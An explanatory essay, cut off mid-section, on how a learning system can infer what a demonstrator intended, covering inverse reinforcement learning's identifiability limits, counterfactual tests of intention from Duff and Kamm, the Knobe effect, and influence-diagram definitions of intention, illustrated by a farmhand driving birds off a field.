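# Asking Demonstrators What They Meant: Explanations, Counterfactual Questions and Test Situations

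## Why does a demonstration not show what was intended?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, the learner, works out what to do by observing someone who already does it, the demonstrator. The learner has only a trace, which is the recorded sequence of states and actions without the demonstrator's thoughts.

Much of this work takes the form of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives each state or outcome a score for how good it is, and the system searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour roughly maximises. Engineers use it because a good reward function for a complicated task is hard to write by hand, and biologists have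 used it to study animals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that it matters a great deal whether the inferred reward function captures the demonstrator's true intentions if the learner is supposed to find out what he wants, but not much if it only has to copy him.

A demonstrator intends the effects he acts to bring about. An effect is an end if he wants it for itself, a means if he wants it because it brings about something else, and a side effect if he foresees it but wants it for neither reason.

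### The tractor and the birds

A farmhand has to take a tractor from the yard to a gate on the far side of a newly sown field. A road runs round the field, smoother but slower. A flock of birds is feeding on the field, and he has seen it. He drives straight across, the engine is loud, the birds fly off, and he reaches the gate. At least four accounts of him fit:

- He was in a hurry and regretted disturbing the birds.
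- He was in a hurry and did not care about the birds either way.
- He was not in a hurry, and drove the birds off to save the seed.
- He was not in a hurry, and simply wanted the birds gone.

If he was in a hurry, disturbing the birds was a side effect, whether or not he regretted it. If he was trying to save the seed, it was a means, and if he just wanted the birds gone, it was an end.

He might also have slid off the road by accident, or not known that the engine would frighten the birds. The example rules out both explanations by stipulating that he turned into the field deliberately and knew the noise would frighten them. So on every remaining explanation, he foresaw the effect and went ahead.

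These explanations lead to different behavior the next day. A learner that thinks he was saving the seed will drive at birds even on mornings when nobody needs to reach the gate, while one that thinks he acted in a hurry and with regret will use the road whenever there is time.

### What a rule over traces can forbid

Some learners look for rules instead of rewards. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) represents behaviour for this task as a finite sequence of states, where each state is a list of which statements are true at a given moment. In the tractor example, "the birds are on the field" is true at first. Later, "the tractor is on the field" and "the birds are in the air" are true. At the end, "the tractor is at the gate" is true and the field is empty. This sequence is the same on all four accounts, and it does not include hurry, regret or dislike of birds.

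Rules over such sequences are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) explains these operators as "at the next time step", "at some future time step", "at all future time steps" and "until". "At all future time steps, nobody disturbs the flock" is a rule of this kind, and a program can check it by reading the trace. "Nobody disturbs the flock on purpose" is not, because no statement in the list corresponds to "on purpose".

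A richer vocabulary would not solve this, because a rule over traces gives each trace one verdict, whatever language the rule is written in. Here "on purpose" covers both ends and means; more exact definitions of intention exist, but they would not change the argument. On all four accounts the farmhand broke the rule against disturbing the flock. He broke the rule against disturbing it on purpose if he was saving the seed or wanted the birds gone, but not if he was in a hurry, with or without regret. The trace is the same on all four accounts, so the rule about purpose would have to both pass and fail it, which no rule over traces can do.

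Rule learners like those in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* receive one set of traces in which people kept the rule and another in which people broke it, and they search for a rule that fits both sets. Suppose an overseer somehow knows what the farmhand was thinking on each drive, and puts the hurried crossings in the first set and the rest in the second. The same trace then appears in both sets, so no rule can fit them.

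One could add "he means to disturb the birds" to the list of statements. The rule could then be expressed, but somebody would still have to decide on which drives the statement is true, which was the original question. Recording more of the circumstances helps a little. For example, a trace that includes the clock and a delivery due at nine makes hurry more likely. Recording the same circumstances more accurately does not help. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, learn temporal logic rules from traces that sensor faults or lost data have damaged. Their method considers sequences that differ from the recorded one in a few places and requires that at least one of them fit the rule. This addresses doubt about what happened, but there is no such doubt about the tractor, and all four accounts would fit even a perfect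 recording of the drive.

### Why many reward functions fit one behaviour

A reward function seems more suitable than a rule because it is at least about what the demonstrator wants. Suppose each consequence of taking the field instead of the road has a value to the farmhand, in arbitrary units.

| Farmhand | Time saved | Rougher ride | Birds' flight in itself | Seed saved | Field minus road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
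| In a hurry, regrets it | 5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| In a hurry, does not care | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Saving the seed | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Wants the birds gone | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

All four accounts rate the field 2 higher than the alternative. Learners commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its worth. The probability of crossing is then e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, under every account. The drive is equally probable under any two accounts, so their likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the learner's odds on the four accounts do not change.

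Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm, has the same problem. It adds up the features of the demonstrated behaviour (minutes saved, birds disturbed, seed saved), calculates the totals that its current reward function predicts, and adjusts the weights until the two match. If the farmhand crosses on 88 mornings in 100, the totals match for all four sets of weights, so the algorithm stops at whichever set it reaches first. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the general point to Abbeel and Ng, who showed in 2004 that matching these totals is enough to imitate an expert but not to identify the expert's weights.

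There are simpler ways to produce rival reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so it too is compatible with what the demonstrator did, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. Another way is to give each place on the farm a credit of any size, and on every move to add the credit of the place the farmhand reaches and subtract that of the place he leaves. If later rewards are not discounted, the credits along the way cancel, leaving only those of the yard and the gate. Both routes share these, so his choice does not change. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that for noisily rational choosers in a known, fixed environment, such credits are essentially the only remaining ambiguity in the reward, and no amount of data removes it.

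By the theorem, behaviour determines the reward of each action in each state, apart from these credits. Here the action is "crossing the field while the birds are there", and its reward exceeds that of the road by 2 in every row of the table. The learner can therefore recover the last column, but not the columns before it, however often the farmhand repeats this one choice. Those earlier columns determine whether the disturbance was an end, a means or a side effect.

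The last column is only as reliable as the learner's understanding of the situation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how models infer travellers' preferences from their routes, warns that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the options and information the traveller had. If the farmhand wrongly believed that the road was flooded, a learner unaware of that belief would conclude that he crossed the field because he liked it.

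### Goals and irrationality

All of this assumed that the farmhand is reasonably good at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when a learner does not assume this. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's skill, laziness and bias. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

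Behaviour alone cannot reveal the demonstrator's reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour. A less trivial construction reverses both parts. If a reward function and a planner together yield the observed behaviour, so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that pursues the negative of whatever goal it receives. In the farm example, this adds a fifth man, who wants above all to leave the birds in peace but reliably does what is worst by his own standards, so he also drives across the field.

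Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve this problem if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, which is the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the perverse bird-lover is about as simple as the ordinary farmhand. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, for instance that he wants nothing and executes a fixed list of responses, or that he wants to do exactly what he does. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify his actual biases, how strong they are and when they operate.

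These claims are not equally certain. Behaviour alone certainly fits every reward function, but the results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, because one can always rig a language to make a favoured explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument for their conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The reversed pair does not depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity will not single out the sensible explanation.

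More observation doesn't solve the problem either, because the argument assumes the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two researchers, compares this to having two physical theories that make identical predictions, so that no data will change their relative probability.

The learner needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation cannot supply them. People evidently share some, since they often agree about who is being irrational. In practice, researchers build noisy rationality into most learners and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate list ways in which it is not. For example, people discount the future differently from the standard model, and they are sensitive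 to risk. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved. The theorem is therefore a good reason to state one's assumptions, but a rather weak reason to give up on inference.

Assuming that people are roughly rational lets us rule out the perverse bird-lover, but it doesn't help us choose among the original four, each of whom acts sensibly given what he wants. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, the same action is rational under two opposite goals. Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and be relying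 on his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards.

Asking a demonstrator what she wanted still requires assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says "I wanted the money", a learner can treat this as evidence of her motive only if it assumes that people's words have some connection with their motives.

### What more demonstrations add

Further demonstrations help when they separate features that occurred together in the first one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) illustrates this with a system that watches short clips of an agent moving coloured shapes about a flat surface and tries to state the task as a small program. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, proposes candidate programs. A planner then works out how else an agent with that task could have proceeded in the scene, and how much distance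 and handling each alternative would have required. A candidate scores well if the agent's actions were a comparatively efficient way of carrying it out. The system multiplies each candidate's scores across demonstrations and returns the ranked list to the model for another round of proposals.

In one worked example, the true task was to move the smallest object to the centre, and in the first clip that object happened to be an orange triangle. After that clip alone, the system's ten candidates were all reasonable but wrong, such as placing the triangle, all orange objects, or the orange triangle in the middle. After three clips with different objects, the system ranked "the smallest object by area" first and gave it nearly all of the probability.

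People face the same ambiguity. The researchers asked 24 participants to write down what they thought each task was, once after one clip and again after two more, and dropped one participant who had misunderstood the survey. The participants' answers were also imperfect, and the system did better with three clips than they did with one. This comparison is rough because the survey was informal and a language model graded the answers. The system also carried out tasks correctly more often than it identified them correctly, so good performance is poor evidence that a learner has understood the intention. For example, a system that has learned "top-right corner" when the task was "any top corner" will pass the test every time.

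One of the clips comes close to illustrating the distinction between means and ends. The agent moves a green circle out of the way and then takes the odd-coloured object to the top-right corner. A planner can discover that moving the circle was not part of the task, because an agent who cared only about the odd-coloured object would still have had to clear a path. Planning cannot identify the tractor driver's goal in the same way, because crossing the field is a good way to reach the gate in a hurry, but also to save seed or get rid of birds.

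Zandonati and colleagues note that the system also gives no probability to a goal that the demonstrator never reaches. If somebody carries a mug to a coaster, hovers, and then sets it down elsewhere, the system will not infer that the coaster was the target, though a human observer might well guess it.

The useful demonstrations for the farmhand are drives in which the columns of the table change separately. On a morning without birds, the man who is saving the seed and the man who wants the birds gone both lose their reason to cross, and each prefers the road by 2. The hurried man who regrets disturbing birds still crosses with probability 0.95, and the hurried man who does not care crosses with probability 0.88. A crossing on such a morning is therefore strong evidence against the seed-saver and the bird-hater, but it favours regret over indifference by a factor of only 1.08. Amin and Singh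 use the term "experimental" for ambiguity that sufficiently varied environments can remove. A learner that only watches has to wait for that variety to occur.

Using other mornings to interpret the demonstration also requires assuming that the farmhand's preferences stay the same from day to day. Other mornings show what he usually wants, but a man who usually hurries may have been protecting the seed on the day of the demonstration. If birds settle only on sown fields, frightening them always saves seed, so observing more mornings can't show whether he is guarding the crop or just dislikes birds.

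## Which hypothetical questions separate an aim from a side effect?

A learner that can talk to the farmhand can describe a morning on which his possible goals would lead to different actions and ask what he would have done, instead of waiting for such a morning to occur. Philosophers have long worked on questions of this kind because criminal law and some moral theories judge a harm that somebody aimed at more severely than one he only foresaw. They usually imagine the action without the effect and consider what would change for the person acting.

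Philosophers disagree about which hypothetical question separates an aim from a side effect. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, a dissertation on intention and moral permissibility, lists three candidates. If the effect had not occurred, we can ask whether the agent's plan would have failed, whether he would have tried to bring the effect about another way, and whether he would have been disappointed.

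### Would the action have failed?

The legal philosopher Duff proposes a "test of failure" in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. An agent intended an effect if he would have regarded his action as a failure had the effect not occurred. If he would still have regarded the action as a success, the effect was a side effect.

Duff applies this test to Mrs Hyam, the defendant in an English murder case. She poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and lit it to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town. She would have failed if the house had not caught fire, if the fire had endangered nobody, or if Mrs Booth had not been frightened. But she would not have failed if everyone had escaped unhurt, so by this test she did not intend death or injury, although she foresaw both as likely. The test picks out means as well as ends, since the fire was useful to her only as a way to frighten Mrs Booth.

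A person can want and foresee an effect without intending it. Duff imagines a teacher who fails Pat's essay because it deserves to fail. Pat has annoyed him all term, and he is glad that the grade will hurt her. If she shrugged it off, he would still have marked the essay correctly, so her hurt is a welcome side effect. When a demonstrator admits that an effect pleased him, it therefore doesn't follow that he aimed at it.

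The words "in the agent's eyes" matter because things may turn out differently from what the agent expected. In another of Duff's examples, a man writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow and asks for money. Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The man clearly intended to deceive her, but applying the test to what actually happened would imply that he didn't, since he got the money without deceiving her. Duff therefore applies the test to what the man believed when he posted the letter, which was that he would get nothing unless he deceived her.

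The learner should likewise ask the farmhand how he saw things when he turned into the field. Suppose he drove at the birds to save the seed and learned afterwards that birds of this kind do not eat seed. If the learner asks him now whether the drive would have failed if the birds had stayed, he may say no, because the seed was never in danger.

One can ask the same kind of question about circumstances, which the action does not cause. Duff describes someone who takes an umbrella he believes is Ian's. He would have failed if he took it because it was Ian's and it turned out to be his own, but he would not mind the mistake if he just wanted to keep dry.

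### Reasons as well as acts

The simplest question to ask a demonstrator is the effect-absent question: "Would you have crossed the field if the birds had been going to stay where they were?" His answer can mislead if he had two aims and either alone would have made him cross.

Suppose the farmhand was in a hurry and also wanted to save the seed. In the units of the earlier table, the time saved is worth 4, the seed is worth 4, and the rougher ride takes away 2, so the field is 6 better than the road. If the birds stay, he loses the seed, but the field is still 2 better, and the probability that he crosses falls from more than 0.99 to 0.88. He can truthfully say he would have crossed anyway, even though he crossed partly to save the seed. A man who disturbed the birds only as a side effect can truthfully give the same answer.

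Duff discusses a similar case, where someone returns a lost wallet to get the reward but would have returned it without one, because he also thinks people should have their property back. Duff's solution is to describe the finder's aim more fully, as getting the reward or returning the wallet to its owner, either of which would be enough to motivate him.

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm deals with the problem in *Intention and Genocide* (2025) by asking about the agent's reasons. The paper concerns how to tell whether a state fighting a defensive war also intends to destroy an ethnic group. Kamm's Counterfactual Test supposes that the act would not have the outcome. If this would give the agent at least some reason not to act, or to switch to an act that did have the outcome, he intended the outcome. If it would make no difference to his reasons, he merely foresaw it. He may have intended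 the outcome even if he would have acted without it, because his other reasons may have been sufficient. *Failures of Just War Theory* (Kamm, 2004) had already worded the test as a question about whether the agent would have a reason not to act.

Unless records of its deliberations survive, outsiders can usually infer a state's reasons only from what it does. Asking whether the state would switch targets can help, because the choice can reveal its reason. Kamm imagines a state that plans to bomb enemy combatants, expects to harm civilians as well, and then learns that the civilians will be safe. If that news would lead it to choose another target that is no more useful militarily but where civilians would be harmed, it intended to harm them. Because the two targets are otherwise equally good, even a weak reason decides between them. Computer scientists have a related definition of intention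 that a program can evaluate from an influence diagram, a map of a decision's choices, uncertainties and values.

The farmhand with two aims reveals them in the same way. Suppose we offer him a quiet tractor that crosses the field just as fast but doesn't disturb the birds. He values the noisy tractor at 6 and the quiet one at 2, so he keeps the noisy one.

A choice between near-equals can also mislead, because it can reveal preferences that played no part in the original action. The teacher who would enjoy Pat's distress might choose the more hurtful of two equally fair ways to tell her the grade. By Kamm's wording, this suggests that he intended to hurt her, but by Duff's he did not, because he would have marked the essay successfully even if she had felt nothing. Duff separates having a reason for an action from acting for that reason, and a learner that relies on switches will sometimes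 mistake a welcome side effect for an aim.

### Acting because of an effect

Kamm gives a counterexample to the Counterfactual Test. An army bombs a military facility, and the bombing also kills civilians. Residents would normally rebuild the facility quickly, making the bombing pointless, but their grief for the dead stops them. If the army had known that nobody would die, it would have called off the raid. The test therefore implies that the army intended the deaths.

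Kamm thinks this conclusion is wrong. The army's aim is to destroy the facility, and the bombs do that by themselves. The deaths only help keep it out of use afterwards. In Kamm's terms, the army acts because the deaths will occur, not in order to bring them about. Kamm compares this to someone who decides to go on living because he will not be in pain. Freedom from pain is a condition of his decision, but it is not his purpose in living.

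A gentler example comes from Kamm's earlier work, which *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) criticises. A host wants to give a party for fun, but will not if she has to clear up alone. She goes ahead because she expects her friends to feel indebted to her and help. She would not give the party unless she expected them to feel indebted, but she does not give it in order to make them feel that way.

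For a similar case on the farm, suppose that the tractor's wheels turn up seed as they cross, and that the birds would eat it if they stayed. This farmhand is in a hurry but would not sacrifice the seed to save time. He also thinks it wrong to chase birds on purpose. He expects the engine to frighten them off anyway, leaving the seed safe, so he takes the short cut. If he had expected the birds to stay, he would have gone by the road.

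To separate him from someone who wanted the birds to leave, we have to ask what he would have done if they had stayed. Kamm supposes that the army destroys the facility, finds that the civilians have survived, and could still kill them easily, without risk or detection. An army that had intended their deaths would do so, so an army that would not did not intend them, even if it expected them and would not have attacked otherwise. For the farmhand, this follow-through question is "If the birds had still been there when you reached the gate, would you have sounded the horn?" The extra step has to be easy and safe because someone who wanted the birds gone might still refuse a harder one, such as walking back across a wet field.

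Kamm's earlier form of the argument relied on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that someone who intends an effect will try another way if one fails. Liao objects that this demands too much. At a party, your enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, and you notice that they include a kind to which he has a deadly allergy. You had not planned to kill him, but you pass the tray so that he will die. If he decides not to eat any, you will not try again. You plainly intended to kill him, although you would not have followed through. Kamm's later wording partly meets the objection by removing effort, danger and discovery as reasons for stopping, but a person may still be willing to kill only when the opportunity arises without his seeking it. A "no" to the follow-through question is therefore evidence against an aim, but not proof.

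A "yes" can also mislead. If the man with the loose seed did not mind chasing birds, he might well sound the horn when he saw them still there, because he would now have a problem that the horn could solve. He would then intend to frighten them, but that would not show he had intended to when he turned into the field. Kamm's argument depends only on the claim that people who intended the effect would follow through. The question therefore works best for effects that a person would be unwilling to aim at, such as deaths.

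Liao also doubts the distinction has moral weight. The host who counts on her friends' sense of obligation seems to take advantage of them, whether or not she gave the party for that purpose. A learner can leave this question of blame open and still need the distinction to predict behaviour.

### "Would you have avoided it if you could?"

Most people would think of this question first, but both men can truthfully answer yes to it. The man who was in a hurry will say yes if he regretted disturbing the birds. The man who was saving the seed will also say yes if he is fond of birds and wishes he had had another way to protect it. Each assumes the question is about his own goal, so the first hears "if you could have reached the gate some other way" and the second hears "if you could have saved the seed some other way".

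The same problem appears in a standard objection to the Counterfactual Test, which Markoč discusses. A bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. If the enemy lost heart and surrendered but somehow no civilian had died, the bomber would be glad and would not go back to kill them. The test therefore seems to imply that he never intended to kill anyone, which cannot be right.

Markoč replies that a bomber who would be glad intended only to bomb the civilians, or to affect them in some way, and did not intend to kill them. This saves the test at a high price. As Markoč admits, the same reasoning implies that someone who pushes a large man off a bridge to save five others need not intend his death, or even the push. (How finely one may divide a harm from what the agent needed is known as the closeness problem.)

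It seems simpler to correct the imagined case. The miracle removes the deaths but keeps the surrender, which the bomber expected only as a result of the deaths. Kamm's 2004 wording, "all else remained the same", leads to this mistake if taken literally. A questioner who removes an effect should also remove whatever the agent expected it to bring about. So if the birds stay, the seed is in danger again.

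The imagined case should keep everything that did not depend on the effect, and the demonstrator has to know that it does. Markoč mentions a bomber whose target, a munitions factory, lies under thick cloud. He cannot see whether he has hit it, so he treats civilian deaths as a sign that he has. Seeing the civilians alive would be bad news for him, and he might continue the raid until he saw them dead, though he does not intend to kill them. The questioner would have to tell him that in the imagined case he knows the factory has been destroyed. The farmhand likewise needs to be told that he would have reached the gate just as soon.

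For the alternative question, then, the learner has to name the goal that it is holding fixed. Two versions are useful here:

- **Reaching the gate is fixed.** "Suppose you had had a quiet tractor, just as fast and no more expensive, that would have got you to the gate without disturbing the birds. Would you have used it?"
- **Saving the seed is fixed.** "Suppose you could have put netting over the seed instead of making the drive, with no more trouble, and left the birds in peace. Would you have done that?"

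The man who was in a hurry and regretted the disturbance would take the quiet tractor. He would not choose the netting, because he would still have to move the tractor. The reluctant seed-saver would gladly use the netting but refuse the quiet tractor, because the birds would go on eating. The alternative must also cost no more, or a man who regrets disturbing birds might turn down the quiet tractor just to save money.

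### The answers side by side

The table gives the answers for one farmhand in each role, assuming each is honest, has a single aim and knows what it is. The man saving the seed dislikes disturbing birds. The man whose wheels turn up seed is the one for whom the birds' flight is only a condition.

| Role of the birds' flight | Effect-absent: cross if the birds would stay? | Alternative, gate fixed: use the quiet tractor? | Alternative, seed fixed: use netting instead? | Follow-through: sound the horn if they stayed? |
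|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | No | No | No | Yes |
| Means | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regretted side effect | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indifferent side effect | Yes | Either | No | No |
| Mere condition | No | No | No | No |

If the birds would stay anyway, the man who only wants them gone prefers the road, because a rougher ride gains him nothing. The quiet tractor and the netting don't give him what he wants either, since both leave the birds on the field. The horn does, because it removes them without any drawback.

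The seed-saver gives the same answers except about netting, because netting would achieve everything he wanted from the birds' flight. If he did not mind disturbing birds, he would have no preference between netting and the drive. He would sound the horn because the seed would still be in danger after he had crossed.

If the disturbance was a regretted side effect, the hurried man has more reason to cross when the birds will stay, and he is relieved if he looks back and sees them still feeding. Duff describes a similar case, in which a bomber gives a warning because she wants the bomb to go off without killing anyone if possible. If people die, she has partly failed in what she set out to do. The test of failure can therefore give a distinctive result for a regretted effect, since the action goes less well if the effect occurs.

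The indifferent man crosses whether or not the birds will stay, and he has no use for netting or the horn. Only the question about the quiet tractor distinguishes him from the man with regrets. In the earlier numbers, regret makes the quiet tractor better by 1, so a noisily rational man with regrets would choose it with probability 0.73, against 0.5 for an indifferent man. A single "yes" therefore favours regret by a factor of about 1.5, which is weak evidence but stronger than the factor of 1.08 from a morning without birds.

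If the birds' flight is only a condition, the farmhand refuses the quiet tractor because its wheels would still turn up seed and the birds would stay to eat it. He would accept a quiet tractor that left the seed buried, as would a man who regretted the flight. He declines the netting because it would not get him to the gate in time. He does not sound the horn because he will not chase birds on purpose.

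No single column identifies all five roles. The effect-absent question groups mere conditions with ends and means, while the follow-through question groups mere conditions with side effects. Together, the two questions sort the farmhands into those who aimed at the flight, those who only relied on it, and those who would have crossed regardless. The alternative questions then separate ends from means, and regret from indifference.

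The man with two sufficient aims does not fit any row. He would still cross if the birds were going to stay, but he would also refuse the quiet tractor and sound the horn. A learner that sees this combination should suspect that he had more than one aim.

A row of answers can also only distinguish between goals that the learner thought to mention. If the farmhand drove the birds off to protect young plants along the edge of the field, he would refuse the quiet tractor and the netting and would sound the horn, just as he would if he wanted the birds gone for its own sake. To find the right alternative to ask about, the learner may first have to ask him why he drove them off.

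### "Did you do it intentionally?"

People use the word "intentionally" for some side effects as well as for aims, and their use of it changes with whether the effect is good or bad. Asking demonstrators whether they caused an effect intentionally can seem simpler than asking hypothetical questions, but it does not reliably separate an aim from a side effect.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories to read. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman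 does not care about helping it. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had caused it intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said that he had not helped intentionally.

The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, and by Duff's test the effect is a side effect in both. To check that the result did not depend on the story being about a company and the environment, Knobe told 42 other people about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill and cares only about taking the hill. When the order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of it, 70% said he had not taken them out intentionally.

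Other researchers have mostly found the same pattern. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful repeats. In one, a large project called Many Labs 2, the standardised difference between the stories was 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026), a study of 2,295 people in Germany, found an even wider split, with 90.5% saying the harm was intentional and 92.5% saying the help was not. But Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 16 different scenarios to 416 Iranian students and did not find the effect. Both the population and the stories differed from Knobe's, so it is hard to know which explains the result.

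Researchers disagree about why people answer this way. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants gave an average of 4.8 for blame but only 1.4 for praise, and those who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggested that the asymmetry may arise because people blame more readily than they praise. He later proposed that people compare the agent's attitude with the one they expect of him. Because they expect him to be reluctant to harm the environment, even indifference seems too favourable to the harm. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) mention a rival explanation by Machery, based on trade-offs, in which the chairman accepts the harm to get the profit but doesn't have to accept anything bad to bring about the help.

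Markoč considers the experiments deeply flawed because "intentionally" can mean either "knowingly", its broad sense, or that the agent intended the effect, its narrow sense. We usually blame people for harm they cause knowingly but praise them only for good they intend, so participants may have switched senses between the stories.

Duff described much the same asymmetry more than a decade before Knobe's experiment. He argued that someone who opens a factory in a poor area just because labour is cheap there does not intentionally benefit the unemployed, even though he knows he will benefit them. But if he foresees a bad effect, we do hold that he brought it about intentionally. Duff's explanation is that calling an effect intentional assigns responsibility for it. For example, an examiner may know that failing a bad thesis will ruin the student's career. Two observers can agree completely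 about what the examiner wanted and still disagree about whether he ruined her career intentionally, because they disagree about what an examiner ought to take into account.

A learner has trouble whichever of these explanations is right. Suppose that demonstrators used "intentionally" about themselves as Knobe's participants used it about the chairman. Someone who harmed something as an indifferent side effect would then say "yes, intentionally" with probability 0.82. Someone who aimed at the harm would say it with probability at most 1, so a "yes" would favour an aim over a side effect by a factor of at most 1.22. With the German figures, the limit is about 1.1. For a helpful effect, the same answer could favour an aim by a factor of more than 4 on Knobe's figures and about 13 on the German ones. The answer would be less informative about harms than about helpful effects, even though the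 learner most needs to know about harms.

The chairman would answer the other questions the same way whether the effect is good or bad. He would have started the programme even if it had no effect on the environment, he has no preference between it and an equally profitable one that leaves the environment alone, and he would do nothing further to bring the effect about. These answers match the row for an indifferent side effect.

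## How can intended effects be computed from a model of the decision?

To answer the effect-absent question, a person imagines his action without one of its effects. A computer can make the same change in a model of his options, their consequences and what each consequence is worth to him, then calculate whether he would have chosen differently. Several formal definitions of intention work this way. They resemble Duff's and Kamm's tests, but a program can apply them.

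### Drawing a decision

The usual model is an influence diagram, a chart of a decision in which arrows run from causes to effects and never lead back to their starting point. The arrows connect shapes, called nodes. Rectangles stand for the person's choices, circles for states of the world, and diamonds for what he values. Each circle has a rule that gives the probability of each of its states, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Each diamond has a rule that computes a number, called a utility, from the values of the nodes that point to it.

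In the diagram for the farmhand who was saving the seed, arrows run from the rectangle "field or road" to the circle "birds fly off", then to "seed saved", then to a diamond worth 4. Another branch leads through "rough ride" to a diamond worth −2. In the diagram for the man who was in a hurry and did not care about the birds, no arrow leaves "birds fly off", and a branch through "time saved" leads to the diamond worth 4. Both diagrams produce the same drive, but only the first has the birds flying off on a path to something the driver values.

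A policy is a choice for every rectangle. Its expected utility is the sum of the total utilities of all the ways things could turn out, each multiplied by its probability. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

### Removing effects

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) assume in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* that a person follows the optimal policy, and they work out what he intends in two steps. They first find the best foreseen outcome, the single course of events with the highest product of utility and probability under that policy. This forecast is optimistic and includes no backup plans. They chose it because efficient planning programs also plan for one likely course of events and replan if it fails.

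They then separate what he intends from what he merely foresees. An intention is a set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose removal would change the optimal policy. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing only part of it would leave the policy unchanged.

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can throw a switch to send it onto a side track where one man is standing. Saving the five is worth 5 to him, the man's death is worth −1, and leaving the switch alone is worth 0. Throwing the switch scores 4, minus a tiny amount for the effort. If throwing it didn't hit and kill the man, it would score 5 and Hank would still do it, so hitting and killing him are side effects. If it didn't save the five, it would score −1 and Hank would leave the switch alone, so he intends to save them.

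The minimal set has more than one member when a person has two aims that would each be reason enough to act. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example in which Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If only one of them died, planting the bomb would still be worth 50. He loses his reason to plant it only if neither would die, so the minimal set contains both deaths and he intends both.

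Testing one node at a time would miss this. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the original account of node removal ambiguous and offers a version that tests nodes one at a time. Ashton acknowledges that under this version, a man who blows up his plane to collect on two insurance policies, either of which would be reason enough on its own, intends neither payout.

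Since a policy covers every rectangle, the definition also applies to plans. Hank might divert a trolley away from one person and towards five because he plans to throw a second switch that sends it onto an empty track. He seems to be endangering five people if we consider only the first switch, but his whole policy is to save all six.

### Inferring values and intentions together

So far the calculation has used the numbers in the diamonds, which a learner watching Hank does not know. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues infer them together with his intention. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any combination of desires, norm and intention, once his action is known, is proportional to this product:

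P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I)

Here A is the observed action, I the intention, D the person's desires, and N the norm he follows, which is either that all lives count equally or that loved ones count for more. A program draws desires and a norm at random from a prior distribution, builds the diagram and solves it. It keeps the draw only if the solution matches the observed action. Each combination's share of the kept draws approximates its probability given the observed action.

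The researchers gave Hank a 10% chance of wanting everyone dead. Otherwise, each track had a separate 5% chance of holding people he wanted dead. They also gave him a 55% chance of putting loved ones first, in which case his brother counted as much as 30 strangers.

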